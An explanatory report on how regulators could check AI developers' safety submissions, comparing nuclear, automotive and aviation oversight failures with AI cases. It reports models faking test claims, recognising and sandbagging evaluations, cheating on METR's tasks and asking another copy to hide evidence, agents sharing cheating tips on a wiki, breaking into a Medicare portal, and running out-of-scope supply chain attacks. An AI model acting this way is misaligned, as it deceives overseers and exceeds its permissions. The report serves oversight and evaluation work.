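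The institute also mentions that companies model their applications on ones the NRC has recently approved. This could make applications longer even if nobody wants that, because each successful application becomes the starting point for the next, reviewers' extra questions add material, and no company wants to be the first to leave something out. AI developers could fall into the same habit once the AI Office has accepted a few Model Reports without objection.

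Charging for review does not seem to be enough to prevent overlong submissions. Unlike the companies Wagner studied, reactor designers pay for the regulator's time. But the NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) put its fees for recent large reactors at about $50–75 million, a small part of the cost of designing and testing one. A company that has spent half a billion dollars on an application has little reason to shorten it to reduce the review fees.

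### When a long file is justified

NuScale's reactor was the first of its kind, and the NRC could not have judged a new cooling system from a brief description. The NRC's reviewers lost time because important evidence was missing, and a page limit would not have fixed that.

Long AI documents can be useful for similar reasons. Anthropic's June card ends with a list of websites the company blocked so that its model could not look up the answers to a test. Most reviewers will never need this list, but one who suspects the model cheated will want it. If a regulator told developers to cut their reports by half, the developers would choose what to cut, and they might remove the test conditions and keep the conclusions.

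NuScale's application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission contained 12,000 pages, but the company kept much of the supporting material in an electronic reading room, where the commission's staff could examine it as needed. An AI developer could likewise submit a short argument instead of its full records, as long as the regulator had the right to inspect all of those records.

### Shorter submissions and what they could hide

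The simplest remedy is a completeness check like the FDA's. The NRC accepted NuScale's first application 11 weeks after receiving it, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, despite the missing tests and piping design. It was stricter with the company's application for a larger version, submitted in November and December 2022. NRC staff requested further information before accepting that application on 31 July 2023.

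Utility Dive reports that the later review took less than two years, compared with more than three and a half for the original. Part of that difference comes from the start date used. Counted from submission, the first application took about 44 months and the second about 29. The stricter check may have contributed to the remaining difference, but the new design also drew on one that the NRC already knew, as NRC (2025) noted.

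A completeness check confirms that a section exists but doesn't assess its quality. It can also encourage padding, since a developer that fears rejection will include anything an official might look for. The NRC now recommends that companies list at the outset every part of the design they are still finishing, testing or analysing. An AI developer could do the same for its unfinished evaluations. Such a list would be more informative than a report that merely looks complete, but the regulator would have to avoid punishing companies for their honesty.

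Another remedy is a short summary, perhaps 20 pages, that links each claim to the records that support it. Reading 40 such summaries instead of the full reports would save about 920 hours a year in the earlier example. If the links also cut the time for tracing a claim from eight hours to six, they would save another 3,600 hours, more than two reviewers' work for a year. However, the developer decides what goes into the summary and can leave an unfavorable result in the records without linking to it. Reviewers could counter this by choosing some of the 45 claims they trace from outside the summary.

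Common templates would make reports easier to compare and omissions easier to notice. They work less well for a new kind of system, because the people who write them have older systems in mind. The NRC's usual review included a chapter on electric power, for example, but NuScale's reactor did not need a safety-grade power supply. Staff could not sensibly review that chapter until they had studied several others to learn whether the reactor would be safe without power. An AI template might have a section for every familiar danger but none for a danger that arises when many copies of a model work together. It would need an open question about what it does not cover.

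Developers could also report only what has changed. Anthropic already does this in part. Its September card has sections on how the new models change the analysis in its latest risk report. The June card also had such sections and was 105 pages longer, so this approach alone does not explain why the September card is shorter.

Reporting only what has changed since the last model saves the most work when successive models are similar, but it can hide gradual drift. If each of eight updates raises a risk by 10%, each may look acceptable, but together they more than double the risk. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, eight updates would take about eight months. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model pursues harmful aims of its own) as "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. One such increase need not worry a regulator,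 but the regulator should compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. It also needs a full report from time to time, because otherwise an error in the original analysis would go unnoticed through every update.

Matching the depth of review to the risk would save the most time. If reviewers traced 45 claims in ten of the 40 reports and only ten claims in each of the others, checking would take 6,000 hours instead of 14,400, and the regulator would need fewer than five people. The NRC recommends forming a small team from several disciplines, before the application arrives, to work out which parts of a design deserve the most attention. Its independent advisory committee had already saved time on NuScale by holding fewer meetings on the less important chapters.

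It is hard to decide which reports deserve less attention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier, and the company made similar judgements about Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. A regulator that took the company's word would give three of the seven cards only a light review. If a developer had underestimated a model, the regulator could miss the error because it had not examined the report closely. Random full reviews of supposedly low-risk models would reduce this danger, and four a year would add 1,120 hours of checking, which is less than one reviewer's annual working time.

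### Can AI do the reading and checking?

A language model could summarise a 300-page report in minutes, but reading takes up only 1,000 of the 15,400 hours in the example. A tool that did all the reading perfectly would therefore cut the workload by about 6%. A tool that could reliably trace claims would save far more time.

Using AI to write submissions could increase reviewers' workload. The labour NuScale needed, two million hours, limited how much it could submit. A developer that can generate a polished section with almost no effort has less reason to ask whether anyone needs it. The text may also read well even where the evidence is thin, so reviewers would lose one of the signs they use to decide where to look.

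AI reviews already appear in developers' own documents. Anthropic's June and September cards both include a review by Claude of the company's alignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes before publication, but a regulator could not treat it as independent, because Anthropic developed both the reviewer and the model under assessment.

The Anthropic card from June also records how Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers in the company's own work. The model claimed to have tested something end to end when it had not, reported a security problem based on a test it never ran, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such failures happen. But a reviewer's main task is to establish whether someone ran a test and what it found, so using a tool that invents its own checks would be worse than using no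 tool.

Before relying on a tool, a regulator would need to know what share of faulty claims it misses and what share of sound claims it wrongly flags. Suppose 90 of the year's 1,800 sampled claims are faulty. A tool that catches 80% of faulty claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would flag 243 claims, 72 of them correctly, and miss the other 18 faulty claims. People could trace the 243 flagged claims in 1,944 hours, so the regulator would need little more than one reviewer for checking instead of nine.

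Missing those 18 faults might be acceptable if they are trivial, but they might be the most persuasive errors in the year's reports. If the developer used a similar model to draft its report, the two models could have the same weaknesses, and the tool would tend to approve the drafting model's mistakes. The regulator could have people trace a random tenth of the claims that the tool had cleared, which would take about 1,250 hours. They would find only about two of the 18 faults, but over several years the results would show whether the tool's error rate matched the one its supplier had promised.

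## How do submissions come to be wrong or misleading?

A reviewer who finds a faulty claim needs to know what caused it, because the cause affects how far to trust the rest of the document. A typing error affects one figure, but a company that hid one bad result may have hidden others. The table illustrates the five main causes of misreporting, using the example of the developer that claims its model gives novices no material help with biological weapons.

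| Route | Example | Trace for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The developer writes that it switched off the safeguards for its trial, but they were on | Logs or witnesses contradict the document, which may look perfect by itself |
| Omission | The developer leaves out a second trial in which the model helped novices more | A missing trial number, an unanswered question, or a fact that someone else knows |
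| Selective testing or reporting | The developer runs several trials and reports the most reassuring one | Unexplained changes of test, odd sample sizes, or measures that differ from the original plan |
| Evidence from a different version | Participants used an earlier model than the one on sale | Names, dates or settings that do not match the release |
| Honest error | A grading mistake marks successful laboratory work as failed | Implausible results, results nobody can repeat, or a later correction |

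A submission can mislead a reviewer even if all its figures are accurate, because the developer can choose which results to report. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 10% of attempts. A batch of 20 attempts then has about a 12% chance of containing no dangerous answers. A developer that ran five batches would have about a 48% chance of getting at least one such batch, and could report it accurately while leaving the other four in its internal logs.

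A submission can be misleading with or without intent, and a reviewer usually can't tell which. If a result is missing, the developer may have concealed it, thought it unimportant or never known about it. An honest mistake also becomes an omission if the developer discovers it and says nothing.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the emissions limits in official tests but not on the road. According to the US Justice Department, the engineer James Liang admitted that he and his colleagues started designing a new diesel engine in about 2006 and realised it could not meet the stricter American standards. They then wrote software that recognised when a car was being officially tested.

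The tests took place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) explains that a car's ordinary sensors can detect this, for example because the front wheels turn while the rear wheels stay still. During a test, Volkswagen's software kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit. On the road, it allowed up to 40 times that limit, Good Morning America reported. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

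The laboratory figures could therefore be accurate measurements of real cars. Volkswagen falsely stated that the cars complied with the rules and concealed the software that made them appear to comply. A reviewer could have checked every figure against the laboratory's records without finding a discrepancy, and repeating the test in the same laboratory would have produced the same result.

Researchers at West Virginia University found that emissions in laboratory tests differed from those in real driving, and regulators then confronted Volkswagen about its software. The company first denied using it, then admitted it in September 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Volkswagen's general counsel acknowledged in court that employees kept deleting files after that admission.

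In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements, thereby admitting deliberate deception. Like Volkswagen's cars, an AI model could behave well in tests and worse in use, even if nobody at the developer intended it.

### The 737 MAX and its two reviewers

Boeing's deception of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with an accurate briefing. It concerned MCAS, a system on the 737 MAX airliner that automatically pushed the nose down. One FAA group judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another decided how much training its pilots needed. In an agreement with the Justice Department (2021), Boeing accepted a statement of facts that sets out what each group knew:

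1. In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn outside normal passenger flying. That matched the original design.
2. Boeing later extended the range in which MCAS could activate from Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which included speeds around take-off and landing. It told the airworthiness group but not the training group.
3. In August 2016, the training group provisionally decided that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training. It relied partly on the outdated description of MCAS.
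4. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them.
5. A week after the simulator session, he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, on the grounds that the system operated outside normal flying. He repeated the request in January 2017. Neither man corrected the training group's misunderstanding.
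6. The FAA published its report in July 2017 without any mention of MCAS, and the airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights, and the training group learned of its wider range only after the first crash. Boeing had a commercial reason to protect the original training decision, because simulator sessions would have cost airlines much more.

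The statement of facts is an admission by the company and does not establish the guilt of individual employees. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

The first problem was that the briefing described a version of the design that Boeing then changed. The two pilots' mistake could have been honest until they learned of the change. By Boeing's own admission, they then deliberately kept quiet about it and gave a misleading reason for deleting the reference.

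Anyone who read only the training group's file would have found it consistent. But the airworthiness group had the correct description, so comparing the two files would have exposed the problem. AI developers also write for several readers, including the AI Office, California's regulators, government testers and the public. Differences between those documents may have innocent explanations, but a reviewer has good reason to ask about them.

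### A different Llama and a late card for Gemini

The best-known AI case of evidence coming from a different version than the one released involved a public ranking. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high position on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it offered for download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena later added it.

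Meta's announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have noticed that Meta had used a different version. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Some people also alleged that Meta had trained its models on test questions, but Meta denied this and the allegation has not been established.

The ranking measured popularity rather than safety, but the same mismatch could undermine a safety claim. A developer might test a version that refuses more requests than the one it sells, or test a model with safeguards that some customers can turn off. Testing a different version need not be misleading if the document states which version produced each result. Evaluators often need a model without safeguards to find out what it can do.

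Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental. The missing card was easier to detect than a missing result inside a finished document, because anyone could see that it hadn't been published. But until it was, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had finished the tests and not published the results, or had not finished the tests.

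### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer that reports its tests accurately can still falsely state that it followed its own rules. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 in this way with the February 2026 release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so.

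*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework then required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

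The Midas Project also challenged OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-term autonomy, and based its conclusion on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement. The watchdog pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High cyber threshold, but OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway. The company also lacked a definitive test of autonomy, and there it concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI's indirect tests may have justified that conclusion, but a reviewer should ask why the company was more cautious about one risk than the other.

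The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so there was an allegation and a denial but no official finding. The evidence was a difference between two public documents. OpenAI had explained its narrower reading of the framework in the system card it published with the model. It misreported only if that reading was wrong, in which case its claim to have complied was false, even though its test results may all have been accurate. The Midas Project thinks the company should have clarified its rules before releasing the model.

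### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

OpenAI has admitted that it was too slow to tell Australia about an intrusion by one of its agents. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. It retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence in Australian time, using documents that the government gave to parliament:

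| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for cybersecurity tip-offs |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |

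The email came 83 days after the intrusion. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened, so a safety document written in July could have honestly left out the incident. After recording the incident, OpenAI waited at least 29 days. A document that omitted it in late August would have been incomplete, and the company could have corrected it.

OpenAI attributed the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said it was better to inform people even with partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). His apology settles that the notification was inadequate, but not whether anyone committed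 an offence, which the government asked a taskforce to consider.

The email contained most of the important facts. OpenAI told the agency that a model had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. But it described the incident as a "security vulnerability", so a busy official could have mistaken the email for a routine report of a software flaw. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the company looked, so Services Australia also checked its own logs.

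There is still a dispute over what OpenAI knew about another incident, in which its agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the allegation was about executives.

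OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity. It accepted that it needed to disclose more, but argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The argument is partly right, because a company that publicised every unwanted action by a model would produce an unmanageable list. But an incident in which agents take over an outside website is clearly serious enough to report.

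The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but did not say when, so OpenAI may have told a regulator on time while telling the public nothing. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar incidents, and that the company had refused to answer. As with the FAA's two groups, one authority's file might have contained what another's left out.

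### Corrections that developers have made

A reviewer can learn from a developer's corrections how errors arise and what the company does when it finds them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a change log, like Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5. A dated note marks results on automated attacks that OpenAI added on 3 August, 25 days after publication, so readers can tell that those results were not part of the evidence available at release.

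The card also discloses a fault in one of OpenAI's older tests of whether models could speed up AI research. The company replaced the test after finding that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. If 20 of 100 problems were impossible, a perfect model would score only 80%. Such a test would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was. A reviewer who saw only the scores would be unlikely to notice the fault, though one who read the problems that every model failed might.

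Other disclosures in the card describe the limits of a result rather than correct it. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in websites, because it had trouble setting up the rest. A model that solved half of those 34 could have scored anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5% on the full set. The range would matter if a safety threshold fell inside it. OpenAI gave the number of missing tasks and a reason, so a reviewer can calculate this range and ask which tasks were missing.

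OpenAI also replaced its older hacking challenges, most of which had become too easy, with 63 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the new models, scored 96.7% on them. The new challenges are more informative about current models, but choosing tasks on which an older model did badly exaggerates the improvement over that model. This makes the new model look more dangerous, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to hide risk, but readers could still overestimate how fast models are improving.

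Even scores for the same model may not be comparable between reports. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from recent versions of earlier models, so the score for GPT-5.5 in the new card may differ from the one at its release. OpenAI also changed how it forecasts the rate at which a model will produce prohibited content. The change may well have improved the method, but it meant the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened in use, which would have helped show whether its forecasts were reliable.

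A developer that publishes no corrections may make fewer mistakes, or it may not be looking for them, so regulators should not treat corrections as proof of carelessness. Corrections are most useful when the developer keeps the earlier version, dates the change and explains whether it affects the conclusion. Zhu found unannounced changes in safety frameworks, which suggests that regulators should not rely on developers to do all this unprompted.

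### When a model recognises the test

A model can also distort evidence while its developer reports the results in good faith. It may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, from clues such as an artificial story, a familiar question or an unrealistically tidy computer system. This awareness does no harm if the model's behaviour stays the same, but it can make a test misleading if the model behaves better because of it.

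Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. A single run can't show how often released models recognise tests, and it gives little evidence about whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

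The effect on a safety claim depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognised 20.6% of tests, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 4%, close to the true 5%. If it recognised 90%, they would measure 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. The developer would then be reporting the same kind of misleading measurement as Volkswagen did, although nobody had programmed the model to behave differently in tests.

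More recent evidence of awareness is less precise. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but gave no rate. Testers often look for such awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which does not reveal everything. Nolan reports that OpenAI, in evaluating its later model Astra, found that the model's written reasoning had become substantially less informative about potential misbehaviour. A lower measured rate of awareness in a future model could therefore mean that it recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned recognising them less often.

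A model might also underperform on purpose. If it recognised a test of dangerous knowledge and gave wrong answers, the developer could honestly submit an inability argument for a model that was able to help. OpenAI takes this possibility seriously enough that hiding true capabilities is among the behaviours at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A low score alone would not reveal it, because a model that lacks the knowledge can give the same wrong answers. A reviewer might notice that the score was oddly low compared with results on related tasks, or that it jumped after a small change to the test.

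### When a model cheats

Cheating usually raises a model's score. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It encountered so much cheating that it could not obtain a reliable result. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

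METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
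| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. But a developer could put any of them in a submission without writing anything false. A reader who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model was unremarkable, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that result roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6's.

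Every rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The most useful submission would report all three results and describe the cheating, which is evidence about the model's behaviour and its ability to exploit weak computer systems.

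METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based that view on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR believes that how often a model cheats can depend on its instructions and on the exact wording of the task. A developer that told its model more clearly not to cheat might get a fairer measure of the model's skill, but the result would say less about how the model behaves when customers do not give that warning. A reviewer would need to see the instructions to interpret the score.

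Agents on the German wiki exchanged advice across many separate tests, so a score from an affected test might partly measure how well they shared shortcuts. Someone who examined one run at a time could miss this, since the useful hint might have come from another agent days earlier. More than 15,000 wiki edits recorded the exchange, but a reviewer of OpenAI's test results would have had no reason to visit the site.

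METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had caught and shared examples, which suggested that its monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It believes that a traditional evaluation before release cannot tell whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

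## How can a reviewer check what a submission says?

A reviewer can check a submission in several ways, from comparing its statements with one another to working inside the developer's offices. The stronger methods need more access, and AI developers usually decide how much to give. The table lists the methods roughly from weakest to strongest, with very approximate costs.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Misreporting it can reveal | What it misses |
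|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check internal consistency | The submission and the developer's other documents | Days | Contradictions, mismatched versions, arithmetic errors | A false account that is consistent |
| Trace a claim to raw data | Transcripts and full results | Hours per claim | Misquoted or selectively described results | Tests missing from the records |
| Rerun the developer's test | The model, the test and its settings | About a week for an automated test, months for a laboratory trial | Invented results, lucky runs, wrong settings | Flaws in the test itself |
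| Run new tests | The model, ideally with safeguards off | Up to months to design, but often cheap to run | Dangers the developer missed or avoided testing | Behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Inspect logs and training records | Internal systems | Months of specialist work | Omitted tests, unreported incidents, false statements about training | Records that someone deleted or never made |
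| Interview staff and work on site | Employees and offices | Hours per interview, or full-time staff | Concealment, and rules that nobody follows | Whatever employees do not know or will not say |

### Comparing documents

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains a good example of a consistency check. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims of its own. Its evidence included a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

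METR compared this with the model's system card. According to the card, three of the 16 first said such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much without a fuller description of it.

Anyone who read both documents could have found the discrepancy, and it changes how much weight the survey deserves. But a reader could not tell from the documents whether the five had good reasons to change their minds. A consistency check also cannot detect a false statement that a company repeats everywhere.

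### Tracing claims, and choosing which ones

To trace a claim, a reviewer asks for and reads the records behind it. For an AI test, these are usually transcripts of what the model did in each run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, according to its list of publications. A reviewer who saw only the scores could easily miss the cheating.

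Few reviewers have time to trace every claim, so they have to sample. If a share *f* of the claims is false, a claim picked at random is true with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* randomly picked claims are all true is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore about:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are false, checking 45 of them gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim, which is why the staffing example used 45 checks. The number of checks needed for a 90% chance rises quickly as false claims become rarer.

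| Share of claims that are false | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The formula assumes that a reviewer who checks a false claim always recognises it. If reviewers recognise only half of the false claims they check, the chance of finding at least one with 45 checks falls from 90% to 68%. The formula also assumes that the developer does not know in advance which claims the reviewer will pick.

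Random checks work badly when a submission contains one important falsehood. If one claim among 400 is false, a reviewer who checks 45 at random has only about an 11% chance of finding it. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to check 360 claims, which would take one person almost two years at eight hours per claim.

Reviewers should therefore always check the decisive claims, meaning those that would overturn the conclusion if they were false. In the biological weapons example, the developer's statement that it switched off the safeguards during the trial is decisive, but the number of laboratory sessions probably is not. Developers could help by marking the decisive claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticised Anthropic for not making clear which evidence was critical to its conclusion.

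Suppose a reviewer checks all 15 decisive claims in a submission and 30 of the other claims at random. If the checks are reliable, the reviewer will find any false decisive claim. If 5% of the other claims are false, the reviewer also has about a 79% chance of finding at least one of them. The random checks are worth keeping because a developer can guess which claims look decisive and take more care with those.

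A submission may still contain many false claims even if a reviewer checks a random sample and finds none. If 24 of 400 claims were false, a reviewer who checked 45 at random would miss all 24 about one time in 20.

### Repeating the developer's test

Rerunning a test is a good defence against selective reporting. If a developer's model gives dangerous help in 10% of attempts, the developer might report one clean batch of 20 attempts and leave out four others. A reviewer who runs a new batch of 20 has an 88% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

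A rerun can also expose honest mistakes. OpenAI misconfigured a set of health evaluations for Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after publication, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A reviewer who had set up and run the evaluations independently might have noticed that the scores did not match.

A reviewer needs to know how the developer scored a test, as well as how it ran the test. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes in some capability tests, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and refuses 20, its score is 80% under that rule and 60% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's choice is cautious because it makes the model look more capable. But a reviewer who counted refusals as failures might wrongly suspect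 the company of inflating its results.

If a test's method is flawed, rerunning the test will usually reproduce the flaw. Anthropic told METR privately that there were methodological problems in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more likely to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

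### New tests by governments

A reviewer can design new tests and so decide what to measure, rather than rely on the developer's choice. AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done this since 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers gave them access voluntarily.

Much of AISI's published testing concerns hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated company networks that a model has to break into. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average and completed a 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. AISI can give successive models from different companies the same tasks, so its results are easier to compare than figures from developers' system cards.

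CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows why testers need time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team understand how the system worked. The team later attacked the released version and found two security flaws, but at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A tester with only a few days might have stopped before finding this attack.

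AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra found behaviour that readers of OpenAI's own safety document would probably not have expected. Before the model's public release, AISI tested in a simulation whether it would attack software outside the scope of its assignment, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

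Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

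OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Those figures would have led a reader to expect Astra to attack less often than Sol, but in AISI's test it attacked more than four times as often. Both results may be right, since most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI used a security test and removed a safeguard.

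The main limitation, which AISI acknowledges, is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often it would do so for customers. AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model, so the first customers did not have this evidence when deciding whether to use it.

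### How much time and access testers get

Private testers often get less time than they think they need. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra. SecureBio cut down its plans to fit, but then received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

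Short testing windows limit how much testers can learn from their own results. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to complete an attack. Testers can run many attempts at once, but in six calendar days, the time SecureBio had, they could fit in only about three rounds if they studied the results of each before designing the next.

A developer can also refuse access altogether. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. The company has cooperated with AISI on other models, but a regulator cannot plan reviews around access that a developer may withhold for any release.

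### The cost of a new test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run cost $168, so all 12 probably cost about $2,000. Nearly all the expense was in designing the network, and AISI can no longer use the network to tell whether a later model is better than this one.

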